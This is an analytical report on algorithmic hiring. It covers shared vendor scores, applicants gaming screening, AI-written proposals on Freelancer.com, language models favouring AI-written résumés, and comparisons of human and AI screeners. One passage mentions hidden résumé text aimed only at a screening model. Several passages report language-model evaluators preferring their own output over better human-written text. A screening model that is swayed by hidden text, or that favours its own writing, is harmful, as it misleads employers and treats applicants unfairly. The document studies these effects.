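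The researchers compare the pymetrics data with an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, rejection from every position was about as common as chance would predict. The researchers suggest that the excess of such rejections in the pymetrics data may therefore come from having a single vendor. But Kline and his colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing apart from the traits they wanted to test, such as race and sex, so there was much less reason for the same applicants to keep failing. The comparison can't separate the effect of the vendor from the effect of real differences between applicants.

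The researchers drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them on 495 of its models. Scoring worked for 939 applicants, and even the least successful of them would have been recommended by 52 models, or 11%. The models used different employers' staff as examples, so their results varied a good deal and no applicant was rejected by all of them.

Since nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also looked at a narrower set of positions for each person, those that shared applicants with the positions the person had applied for. An applicant choosing among these at random would need 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. The researchers also found 42 models that more than one company used. An applicant who was scored by the same model twice within the 330 days would have got the same score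 both times, so the second application could not have helped.

### Why shared errors last longer

When Ana's two potential employers share the vendor's ranking, she ends up without a job 24% of the time. With separate recruiters, this happens only when both rank her last, which is 9% of the time. Separate recruiters also make it easier to discover a mistake. If the first firm rejects Ana and she succeeds at the second, her success is evidence that the first firm was wrong, and that firm may learn of it from her references or her next application. If both firms reject her because of the same score, neither gets this evidence.

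Heavy reliance on one score makes the problem of selective labels worse. An employer that has hired few restaurant workers can look in other employers' records for evidence of how they perform. But if all those employers have used the same score, they have rejected the same kinds of people, and pooling their records won't supply the missing evidence.

Sharing data makes each employer better informed, but it can also make it more likely that all of them wrongly give up on a group of workers. Suppose 70% of restaurant workers would do well in a job, and five employers each try two of them. Each employer gives up on restaurant workers if fewer than 60% of those in the data available to it succeeded. An employer with only its own records continues only if both succeed, so it has a 51% chance of giving up, and the chance that all five give up is about 3%. If a vendor combines the ten results in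 one model, all five give up if fewer than six workers succeed, which has a 15% chance of happening. Sharing data therefore cuts each employer's chance of giving up from 51% to 15%, but makes it more than four times as likely that no employer discovers how good restaurant workers are.

Hedden and Raghavan prove that if everyone picks whatever looks best at the time, then over a long enough period a society with shared information is more likely than one divided into separate groups to misjudge which of two options is better. They consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, although they doubt it is decisive. Some platforms deliberately show users less certain options. Employers also can't all hire the same person, so most have to try people the ranking placed lower.

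To see how much that helps, they simulated firms hiring from a pool of 100 candidates over 200 rounds. Firms that started with different information still made better hires overall than firms that all started with the same limited information. The best hires came from a single shared system that started with all the separate firms' information. But in the simulation, every firm could see how the others' staff performed. Real employers rarely publish their performance reviews, and a vendor would have to persuade its clients to hand them over. The simulation also provides little evidence about people ranked too low for any firm to reach.

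A shared model makes some errors easier to detect because an auditor can examine it. Researchers used the pymetrics models to score the same 939 people, a task no one could have asked hundreds of recruiters to do. Such an audit can find inconsistent scores or differences between groups, but it can't show how a rejected applicant would have done the job, since that would require hiring them.

### Arbitrary scores and the case for randomness

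In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) ask whether employers wrong the people they reject for no good reason. They call a selection method arbitrary if it serves the employer's own aims badly, which is close to what divergence means in this report. One example is a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. Another is a model that gives lower scores to everyone who went to Williams College because its training data happened to include a few bad employees from there.

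They conclude that a single employer does no wrong by using such a method, unless it discriminates on grounds such as race or breaks a promise about how it will choose. An applicant who complained would be claiming that the employer has a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently, and employers owe applicants no such duty. The rejected Williams graduate can still apply to other employers.

But if every employer uses the same model, the graduate loses access to a large part of the labour market, and Creel and Hellman argue that such a serious harm needs a justification. An arbitrary score provides none, and although an accurate score helps employers, Creel and Hellman think even this may not be enough if the exclusion is wide. Kyle Behm may have been excluded in this way. Hedden and Raghavan take his story from a book by Cathy O'Neil. After a series of rejections, he learned that all the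 firms he had applied to used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that monoculture does not leave more people without work. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will miss out however many algorithms the employers use. An applicant rejected by one firm may also still be hired by another, since the runner-up at the first firm may rank first at the second once the top candidate has taken a job. When firms use separate rankings, a candidate can miss out even if every firm ranks them second. Hedden and Raghavan see little value in passing an automated screen if it doesn't lead to a job.

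This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture raises unemployment, but it is less convincing against Creel and Hellman. They can accept that ten people must miss out and still object if those people were rejected for having gone to Williams College. Who is hired also matters more to employers than how many are. In the example with Ana, one of the three applicants is left without a job under either arrangement, but the best applicant is left out more often under the shared ranking.

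Creel and Hellman's remedy is to add some randomness. Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose that, of ten well-qualified applicants, one model rejects only Alice and another rejects only Juan. If the software picks one of the models at random for each decision, neither Alice nor Juan will be rejected everywhere, and average accuracy won't fall.

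Choosing between models at random does give up some accuracy, though, compared with averaging them. If two models each correlate at 0.40 with performance and at 0.50 with each other, their average correlates at 0.46 with performance, while a random choice between them stays at 0.40. Hedden and Raghavan favour combining models by averaging. Averaging would give an employer better hires this year, but it could reject the same people every time. With random choice, some of those people would occasionally be hired, and employers could learn whether their scores had been too low.

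## How applicants change what a score means

Applicants can learn what earns a high score and write their résumés accordingly, but the calculations so far have mostly treated résumés as fixed. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant of Goodhart's law covers applicants who adapt in this way. How much less useful a score becomes when they do depends largely on how difficult it is for each of them to adapt.

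The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that an action can inform employers about ability if it costs able people less than it costs others. Suppose the support firm asks for a letter explaining how the applicant would handle a particular complaint, and a chance at the job is worth $50 to everyone. Strong problem-solvers can write a good letter in half an hour, and that time is worth $15 to them. Weaker ones need a whole evening, which is worth $80 to them. Only the strong applicants write a good letter, so the letter identifies them even if writing it taught them nothing.

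If a language model cuts the cost of writing a good letter to $1 for every applicant, they all send one and the firm learns nothing from it. The firm would also have learned nothing if a good letter had always cost everyone $15.

### Gaming, improvement and clearer presentation

An applicant who games a score raises it without becoming better at the job. Applicants can also raise a score by improving at the job or by presenting true information that the software had missed. For example, someone who changes "help desk" to "customer support" because the posting uses that phrase corrects an error in a keyword score. Hidden résumé text that only the screening model is meant to read is gaming by any definition, because it gives the employer no information about the applicant.

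Practice is hard to classify as either gaming or improvement. Suppose an applicant spends a weekend on sample questions for the firm's customer service test, and her score rises by one standard deviation. If the test has a validity of 0.4, the firm will expect her to resolve two more problems a day than it would have expected before. If the practice helps her resolve only an extra half a problem a day, a quarter of the expected gain is real. The firm overestimates her gain by one and a half problems a day, as it might if she had gamed the test, though she did nothing dishonest.

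Having a language model correct a letter for an applicant with weak written English is hard to classify as gaming or clearer presentation, because it can make the score better or worse depending on the job. The mistakes are irrelevant to a warehouse job, so removing them probably brings the score closer to job fit. For a support job in which staff write to customers unaided, the mistakes are evidence of how well the applicant would do the work, and the corrected letter hides that evidence. The mistakes matter much less if the firm gives its support staff the same writing tool.

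### What cheap AI writing did to cover letters

The most detailed evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. They used a language model to score proposals on nine questions, for a total of 0 to 18. Five questions were about whether the proposal engaged with the particular job, and four were about general matters such as grammar, tone and relevant experience. The job-specific questions counted double, and proposals that nearly copied the worker's others got no marks on those questions. Click records also showed how long most workers took between opening the posting and applying.

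Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a proposal that was one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering their bid by $25.67, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more closely to the job, and this held even when Galdin and Silbert compared proposals by the same person. Among the workers who got the job, those whose proposals scored three marks higher were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. The average worker spent only a minute and a half reading the posting and writing the proposal, so even a little effort had been enough to make proposals informative.

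By the spring and summer of 2024, the value of a one-standard-deviation better proposal had fallen to $14.85. Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.9 marks, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, the ones that took longer had lower marks. Marks no longer predicted five-star completion, though time spent on the proposal still did. The later period includes only 1,659 hires, enough to rule out a link between marks and completion as strong as the earlier one, and it is unknown how the workers who weren't hired would have done.

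Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. Workers in the top fifth by ability got jobs 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth got them 14% more often. These figures come from the simulation, which infers ability from the workers' prices and the time they spent, though they are often repeated as if someone had observed them. Employers in the simulation were very slightly better off. They hired weaker workers, but average wages fell by 5% because workers had to compete on price. The support firm pays a fixed salary, so it would get the weaker workers without paying less.

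Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com's AI tool, which writes a proposal with one click. The platform introduced it in April 2023, but only for workers on the more expensive membership plans. The data cover 5.8 million applications to about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. The economists measured tailoring by the cosine similarity between each proposal and its job posting, a score based on the words the two share, with rare words counting for more.

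The economists estimated the tool's effect by comparing how proposals changed among workers with and without access. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. Workers who had previously sent generic proposals gained most, so the tool narrowed the differences between applicants. Access may also have raised workers' chance of hearing from employers by about 5%, but this estimate failed the economists' robustness checks.

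Employers began giving tailoring less weight in the first month after the tool's launch. The link between tailoring and hearing from the employer fell by 52% after the launch, and the link between tailoring and a job offer disappeared. Employers could not see who had used the tool. The link between tailoring and hearing from the employer fell by 70% for proposals written with it and by 36% for proposals written without it, so workers who still tailored their own proposals got less credit for it. Employers who had hired on the platform before discounted tailoring more than newcomers did. The link between a worker's reputation score and hearing from the employer grew by 22%, which favours people who already have a record.

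Cui and colleagues found no visible change in how many jobs employers filled, how many jobs workers completed, or what employers paid. This is compatible with the simulated 19%, because employers can fill as many jobs as before with weaker workers, and completion is a coarse measure of quality. But it does show that employers with good alternatives can lose one signal without obvious damage in the first few months. The two studies also use the same platform over overlapping periods, so their evidence is not fully independent. GPT-4 came out five weeks before the tool, and the fall in the links has no comparison group, so some of the fall may be due to GPT-4 or other general chatbots.

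In both studies, employers read the proposals without scores from screening software, and the platform ranked workers mostly by reputation. The results still bear on screening scores because the cosine similarity that Cui and colleagues calculated is close to what a similarity score measures. Employers on the platform roughly halved the weight they gave that similarity. Software with fixed weights would have kept scoring tailored text as highly as before until somebody changed it. Most employers also have no equivalent of Freelancer.com's ratings to use instead.

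### When writing help makes hiring better

Some writing help seems to have the opposite effect. In *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) studied a tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar. According to Cui and colleagues' summary, the tool helped workers find jobs without making employers less satisfied. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) attribute the increase in hiring to clearer résumés. If the tool had disguised weak workers, we would expect employers to have been less satisfied with the people they hired.

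Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) found in *Does AI cheapen talk?* that generative AI could make evaluators either more or less accurate. According to Qian and Yu, the direction depended on how AI changed the signals of applicants with different levels of expertise. The experiment took place in a controlled setting, so it is better evidence of the mechanism than of how often each outcome occurs in real hiring.

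A simple model can produce all of these results. Suppose the quality of a letter is

letter quality = b × ability + irrelevant differences

where b is how strongly the letter depends on the applicant's ability. The irrelevant differences include typing mistakes and unfamiliarity with the conventions of job applications. With ability measured in standard deviations, the correlation between letter quality and ability is b / √(b² + d²), where d is the standard deviation of the irrelevant differences. The table uses invented values.

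| Kind of help | b | d | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| Corrects irrelevant mistakes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Writes a similar letter for everyone | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| Helps experts show what they know | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.71 |

A spelling checker mostly reduces d. A tool that reads the posting and writes the whole proposal reduces b, because applicants who don't understand the job can now send a proposal that makes it look as if they do. The same tool could raise b in a field where only experts can give it good instructions and notice its errors.

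Galdin and Silbert provide some support for this explanation. Before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com valued job-specific proposals, but the value they put on general qualities, including good English, was not clearly different from zero. A spelling checker would therefore have removed little information that those employers relied on. This finding doesn't explain why the workers whom Wiles and her colleagues studied got more jobs, unless clearer writing also helped employers see the workers' skills. An experiment could test the explanation by giving some applicants a spelling checker and others a tool that writes the whole letter, then measuring how well the people hired from each group did the job.

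### Models that prefer AI-written applications

Language models now write many applications and also score them. Researchers call it self-preference when a model scores its own writing higher than writing by people. In screening, this would reward applicants for using the same language model as the employer.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether language models prefer their own writing, using 2,245 real résumés written before such models were in wide use. They removed the summary from the top of each résumé and had several models write a new one from the rest, within a set range of lengths. A model then saw two summaries of the same person's career, its own and the original, in random order, and chose the stronger.

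A model might choose its own summary only because that summary is better written. To account for this, Xu and colleagues adjusted statistically for features such as length, tone, word choice and overlap with the rest of the résumé, and had 18 people judge pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. After the adjustment, the larger models still chose their own summaries over the human ones by a margin of 67 to 82 percentage points. A margin of 82 points means the model picked its own summary 91% of the time. Three models that the researchers checked against the human judges kept choosing their own version even when the judges preferred the human-written original.

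Preferences between models were weaker and less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of two other models by 12 to 16 points after the adjustment, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. None of these preferences was statistically significant with the human judges as the standard.

They also simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. The model chose four résumés from each pool of ten, which contained a human and an AI version of five people's résumés. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely than the human versions to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. At 60%, they would take about two and a half of the four places on average, compared with two if both versions were equally likely to be chosen.

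Employers have reason to worry about this preference even if the AI summaries are better written. The two versions describe the same person, so preferring one doesn't reflect job fit, except in jobs where writing matters. The preference could put a weaker applicant with an AI summary ahead of a stronger one without. But the experiment probably overstates the effect on real screening, because the models in the paired tests saw only the summaries, with no job description or work history. The models also date from 2024 or early 2025.

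Xu and colleagues reduced the preference by telling the models to ignore who had written the text. GPT-4o's margin fell from 82 to 61 points, and Llama 3.3's from 79 to 30. Taking a majority vote between GPT-4o and two very small models cut GPT-4o's original margin to 30. Replacing the small models' votes with coin tosses would still have cut it to 41, because the two random votes would have overruled GPT-4o a quarter of the time. A smaller preference is therefore weak evidence that the panel chose better applicants.

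*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if every applicant uses AI. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote a cover letter for each of 50 candidates. Nine of the eleven also scored the applications from 1 to 10, seeing the CV alone, the letter alone, or both. With four repetitions, they produced 414,000 evaluations. Because every model wrote a letter for every candidate, the study could compare different models' letters for the same candidate.

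When the evaluators saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the evaluators' average, and those by Llama-3.1-8B, a small free model that runs on a laptop, scored 0.53 below it. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. Self-preference became more noticeable by comparison, but DeepSeek V4 Flash, which showed the most, favoured its own letters by only 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none.

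To see whether this could change who gets hired, Pagan and colleagues used each evaluator's CV-only scores to split the candidates for a job into a stronger 25 and a weaker 25. They then gave all the stronger candidates letters written by one model and all the weaker ones letters written by another. The worst pairing pushed an extra 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half. But even when everyone used the same writer, 7.6% to 9.5% of the stronger candidates, or about two in 25, fell out of the top half. The worst pairing therefore displaced about as many strong candidates as the ordinary noise in the scores did. Real applicants are also unlikely to divide so neatly, with every strong candidate using the worst tool.

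The preferences seem to come mostly from measurable features of the text. Evaluators who saw only the letter rewarded similarity to the job advertisement far more than anything else, followed by readability. Once the researchers accounted for such features, knowing which model had written a letter explained almost nothing more. This may also be why AI-written CVs did so well in Privacy International's tests. The study's main limit is that the candidates never applied for these jobs. Pagan and colleagues matched CVs to postings themselves, and even the stronger candidates averaged only 4.8 out of 10 when evaluators saw both CV and letter. The shifts in ranking are also measured against the models' own CV-based rankings, which may not match how well people would do the job.

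### What an employer can still learn

Computer scientists call this kind of problem strategic classification, after a 2016 paper of that name by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues. An institution announces a rule, and people spend effort or money changing their data to get a better result from it. If everyone can inflate their data equally easily, the institution can raise the score it requires. Inflation does more harm when some people are better at it than others.

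The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik analysed such differences in *Muddled Information* (2019). In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022), they concluded that an institution using fixed weights should give manipulable data less weight than the data seem to justify. Suppose, for example, that the support firm predicts quality, which has a standard deviation of 1, by multiplying the mark for a letter by a weight. Each applicant inflates the mark by that weight times their gaming ability, which has a standard deviation of 2 and is unrelated to quality. Only a weight of 0.5 fits the data it produces. If the firm instead commits to 0.42, it appears to ignore useful information, but applicants inflate their marks less and the firm's average squared error falls from 0.50 to 0.46.

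Qian and Yu ask whether a cleverer rule could do much better. In their model, an employer has a fixed share of applicants to hire. It can see each applicant's observable quality, which sums up credentials and work history. It can't see latent quality, which covers everything else that matters for the job, such as patience with angry customers. Applicants submit a report about their latent quality, which could be a cover letter or a take-home exercise. An honest report or an understated one is free, but an exaggerated one costs

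cost = c((report − latent quality) / manipulation ability)

where the function c starts at zero and rises more and more steeply. Manipulation ability is how cheaply someone can make a report look better, and it adds nothing to their work. The job is worth 1 to everyone, so nobody will spend more than 1 to get it.

Suppose c squares its input. Priya has a latent quality of 6, and Sam has 3. Their observable quality is the same, but the firm would prefer Priya.

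| Manipulation ability | Report the firm requires | Cost to Priya | Cost to Sam | Who meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for both | 7 | 0.25 | 4.00 | Priya |
| 7 for both | 12 | 0.73 | 1.65 | Priya |
| 2 for Priya, 7 for Sam | 9 | 2.25 | 0.73 | Sam |

When both Priya and Sam get better at exaggerating, the firm can raise its requirement and still identify Priya, though she has to do more to prove herself. When only Sam gets better, no requirement can admit Priya and exclude Sam. An applicant meets a requirement if their latent quality and manipulation ability add up to at least the required score, and Sam's total is now 10 to Priya's 8.

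The requirement therefore selects on the sum of the two qualities. If latent quality has a standard deviation of 1, manipulation ability has a standard deviation of s, and the two are unrelated, the correlation between the sum and latent quality is 1/√(1 + s²), which is 0.71 when s is 1 but only 0.10 when s is 10. Qian and Yu prove more generally that as manipulation ability varies more among applicants who look the same on paper, the value of reports shrinks towards zero under every possible rule, including rules that offer different chances of a job for different reports. The best rule approaches hiring on observable quality alone. They call this "strategic feature collapse".

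Reports are still slightly useful if manipulation ability has an upper limit. Suppose latent quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and manipulation ability evenly from 1 to 10. Nobody will exaggerate by more than 10, so anyone who submits a report of 17 must have a latent quality of at least 7. Only 5% of applicants would do so, but their average latent quality would be 9, compared with 5 for all applicants.

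Qian and Yu turn this into a dual-track rule. The employer hires applicants whose observable quality is above a cutoff without asking them for a report. Some applicants below the cutoff can still be hired by meeting a very demanding requirement, and the employer raises the cutoff slightly to make room for them. When the ability to manipulate varies widely among applicants, this simple rule captures nearly all the benefit that any rule could get from reports, after subtracting the burden that reporting places on applicants.

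That benefit may be tiny. If manipulation ability ran from 1 to 100 in the example, the requirement would have to be 107, and fewer than one applicant in 200 would meet it. The employer also needs to know the upper limit of manipulation ability. If a new language model raised that limit from 10 to 13 without the employer noticing, people with a latent quality of 4 could report 17. New models arrive every few months, so few employers could keep such a requirement up to date.

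But the employer may have little reason to drop a useless requirement. Qian and Yu give an example in which the firm hires exactly the same people with or without a report, but the report burdens them almost as much as the job benefits them. A firm that ignores applicants' time would have no preference about whether to require the report. In practice it might prefer to drop it, since good applicants can go elsewhere.

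The collapse depends on the assumption that manipulation ability is unrelated to latent quality among applicants with the same observable quality. Qian and Yu find this plausible for surgeons, whose skill at polishing a résumé with AI is weak evidence of their skill in surgery. It is less plausible for a support job in which staff use a language model all day. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.5. When manipulation ability has a standard deviation of 10, their sum has a correlation of 0.57 with latent quality, compared with 0.10 if they are unrelated. The firm can then keep using reports, because people who are good at producing them also tend to be good at the job.

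If the correlation is −0.5, the figure becomes −0.42, and an impressive report is a bad sign. This could happen if AI helps weaker applicants most, as some of the evidence that Qian and Yu cite suggests, though none of it tests their assumption directly. The firm would then do better to ignore reports, because if it rejected the best ones, applicants could submit more modest ones without extra effort.

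Falling back on observable quality helps only if the employer can verify it and it predicts performance. The model assumes both. Applicants also write the work history on an ordinary résumé, and the employer may not check it before scoring. In the market that Galdin and Silbert modelled, what employers could observe about workers, including their reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Years of experience are easy to verify, but Sackett and colleagues found that they barely predict performance. A support firm that stopped trusting cover letters would probably learn more by watching applicants resolve a few sample complaints, since work samples predict performance much better.

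## Whether scores serve employers better than recruiters do

A support firm that gives up its screening software still has to fill 100 jobs from 1,000 applications. People usually defend screening scores by pointing out that recruiters, who would otherwise choose, rely on proxies too, such as a well-known former employer or a confident manner. Some recruiters also have to predict things other than performance. *Delegation in Hiring* (Cowgill and Perkowski, 2024) points out that outside recruiters must anticipate which candidates would accept an offer, as well as which ones the employer would want.

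Defenders of scoring also argue that recruiters are less consistent than software. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score interviews with the same 1,019 applicants. The recruiters' marks, and how well they predicted later employment, varied with the time of day. Recruiters also tended to mark every answer much like the first and used a narrow range of marks. The AI tool's marks were stable through the day and more spread out. The argument from consistency is weaker for language models, because Privacy International found that their scores can change from one request to the next.

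An inconsistent recruiter can predict performance less well than a formula, even if the recruiter's average opinion would predict it better. Suppose a recruiter's average opinion of each applicant, over many readings of the same résumé, would correlate at 0.45 with performance. If a single reading has a reliability of 0.40, it would correlate with performance at 0.45 × √0.40, or 0.28. A fixed formula with a correlation of 0.35 would do better than that single reading.

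If both premises are true, a score's divergence from the employer's goals is not enough reason to drop it. The employer has to compare the score with its recruiters and keep whichever picks better workers. The premises don't settle which that is, because a score can be consistent and still wrong. The employer needs evidence about actual hires, and the quality of that evidence depends on how well the chosen outcome reflects the employer's goals.

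### Managers who overruled a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that adopted one vendor's online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test covered computer skills, personality, cognitive skills and job situations. It rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they preferred.

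The economists measured how long workers stayed. This mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, and the first weeks were spent in paid training. Locations adopted the test at different times, so the economists could compare those that had it with those that didn't yet. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, so managers with the test did better than managers without it.

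The economists looked at 91,000 people hired by 445 managers after the test was introduced, to see what happened when managers overruled it. They counted an exception each time a manager hired an applicant over a higher-rated one who went unhired, then divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose a manager has five jobs, ten green applicants and five lower-rated yellow ones, and hires four greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired over six greens, which makes six exceptions out of a possible 50, or 12%. The average rate was 22%.

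Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those who overruled the test more often hired people who stayed less time, about 6% less when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew better, those who did it more often should have made better hires.

This was not an experiment, and the data did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. But the pattern also held where there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. The economists also compared applicants whom a manager had passed over and hired in a later month with those hired ahead of them. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer.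 Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, but that difference could be due to chance.

Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people at six of the firms, which had recorded output per hour for 62,427 workers. Output needs checking separately from length of stay because the support firm's strong problem-solvers leave sooner than its weaker ones, so a manager who spotted them would look bad on length of stay while doing what the firm wanted. The margin of error allows a gain of at most about 1% in output per hour for each standard deviation of exceptions. The strong problem-solvers resolve twice as many problems as the others, so managers who were choosing people like them should have produced a much larger effect.

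Output per hour is also a proxy. A call-centre worker can handle more calls by ending them before the customer's problem is solved, so hiring patient people might not improve a manager's results on either measure. These jobs also gave managers little chance to use what they knew, because each worker did a single task alone and managers generally did not supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers' judgement may be more useful in jobs with more complex tasks. The finding also does not show that firms should forbid all exceptions, since a manager who makes very few may have good reasons for them.

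### A résumé model against human screeners

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, compared a model with experienced screeners in a randomised experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The model's developers trained it on four years of applications to predict who would get a job offer, and counted anyone who had not got an interview as a failure. About 40,000 people applied during the experiment, and the model gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of these, chosen at random, went straight to an interview, while the rest went through human screening as usual. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

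Human screeners approved only about half of the candidates the model chose, and another fifth withdrew. The remaining 30% would have been rejected under the old system. When such candidates were interviewed because the model had chosen them, 37% passed. They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates chosen by both the model and the screeners, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. This is surprising, because agreement between two evaluators is normally a good sign.

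Cowgill attributes the model's gains to screeners giving the wrong weight to a few facts. The gains came from applicants without a referral, an elite degree or earlier experience. Screeners had usually rejected such people but had let some through, more or less at random, and the company had records of how those few did. If the screeners had rejected all of them, the model could not have learned how such applicants perform. The screeners' inconsistency therefore improved the training data, even though it made individual decisions worse. A company that hands all its screening to the model loses that source of information, unless it deliberately selects some applicants whose prospects are uncertain, as the model with a bonus in *Hiring as Exploration* did.

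The comparison of interview results favours the model, because developers had trained it to predict that outcome. An interview pass also records only what the firm's interviewers thought. Cowgill therefore looked at the code that new staff wrote. Engineers hired only because of the model added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more lines per day. This measure is closer to job fit, although a good programmer may solve a problem in fewer lines. Colleagues at the company review each contribution, which makes padding less likely.

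Cowgill's figures imply that about 120 people got an interview only because of the model and that about 40 of them joined, which is a small group for measuring productivity. The paper is also an unfinished draft, with some comparison figures left blank. The model counted words such as "directed" and "served" in résumés from before language models could write them. Applicants today could add such words with almost no effort.

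### Interviews conducted or scored by AI

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which compared human and AI interviewers rather than testing a score. A recruitment firm received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. It randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The main results compare the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or to the AI, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*. In every case, a human recruiter made the decision after reviewing the interview and a standardised test.

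Of the applicants interviewed by AI, 9.73% got an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a recruiter. Applicants interviewed by AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. The firm's own recruiters had expected the AI to do worse on both offers and retention. Applicants who accepted an offer after an AI interview were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month, so the extra offers don't seem to have gone to weaker people. In a revised version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. They attribute the gains mainly to more consistent interviews, which gave recruiters more relevant information.

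This supports the premise about consistency, but it doesn't show much about whether software judges applicants better than people do. Recruiters who reviewed an AI interview were also judging a conversation they hadn't taken part in, and they gave more weight to the language test. Some of the gain may come from separating the interviewer from the judge, which a firm could do without AI. The retention measure also covers only 30 days, which is long enough to rule out the worst mismatches but doesn't show who resolves customers' problems.

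*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka and Palikot, 2025) describes two field experiments in which recruiters drew up shortlists with or without reports from AI interviews. Candidates shortlisted with the reports passed a final human interview at a rate 17.5 percentage points higher in one experiment and 20 points higher in the other. The outcome was again an interviewer's opinion, though the interviewers did not know how candidates had been shortlisted. The standard errors were 8.5 and 11.8 points, so the true gains could be much smaller, and the second could be due to chance.

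Avery and colleagues make the most direct comparison between an AI tool's scores and recruiters' scores, because both were based on the same interviews. The applicants had sought programming, web design and content jobs in the United States. The tool's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether applicants had jobs a year later and how senior those jobs were. But these outcomes measure success in the labour market, which depends on other employers' choices, rather than performance in the jobs applicants had sought. Most Fortune 100 companies use the same tool. If some of them also scored these applicants, the scores may have predicted who got jobs partly because they influenced those companies' hiring decisions.

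Using an accurate score can also drive away applicants. In the same study, asking for a recorded interview cut the share of applicants who continued by 53%, compared with 20% for a live online interview. Those who left included some of the best-qualified applicants. In Aka and Palikot's experiments, 75% of candidates invited to an AI interview did not complete it, though whether they finished seemed to depend more on how keen they were to find work than on how well they would have done.

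Suppose the support firm's recruiters read all 1,000 résumés and their judgements have a validity of 0.3. The 100 people they hire would resolve an average of 17.6 problems a day. If the firm instead scores recorded interviews with a validity of 0.4, but 530 applicants drop out, the average would be 17.7. Losing those applicants removes almost all the benefit of the better score, even if they are no better than those who stay.

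### When human review adds information

Many employers use both judges, with software screening first and a person making the final choice. They often expect the person to catch the software's mistakes. Whether this works depends on how accurate the reviewer is and on how far the reviewer and the score make the same mistakes. Let s be the validity of the score, h the validity of the reviewer's judgement, and θ the correlation between the two. If the employer gives each the best possible weight, then

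validity of the combination = √((s² + h² − 2shθ) / (1 − θ²))

The table shows the result for a score with a validity of 0.40. The last column is for an employer who averages the two judgements after putting them on the same scale.

| Reviewer's validity | Correlation with the score | Best weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
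| 0.20 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

A reviewer who is as accurate as the score helps a great deal if their judgement is unrelated to it, but hardly at all if the two nearly always agree. A weaker reviewer adds nothing once their validity, h, falls to θ × s. In the last row that threshold is 0.17, barely below the reviewer's validity of 0.20. Giving this reviewer's judgement the same weight as the score leads to worse hires than using the score alone. A validity of 0.20 is not unusually low, since Sackett and colleagues estimate 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

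*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* used records of nearly 800,000 applicants to eight American technology companies. The researchers trained one model to imitate the companies' screeners and another to imitate their hiring managers, then compared how the two ranked the same people. The average correlation was 0.43, from 0.35 for legal and public relations jobs to 0.49 for finance and accounting. Both models saw only résumés and job details, but real managers also meet the applicants, so they may agree with the screener model less than the manager model does.

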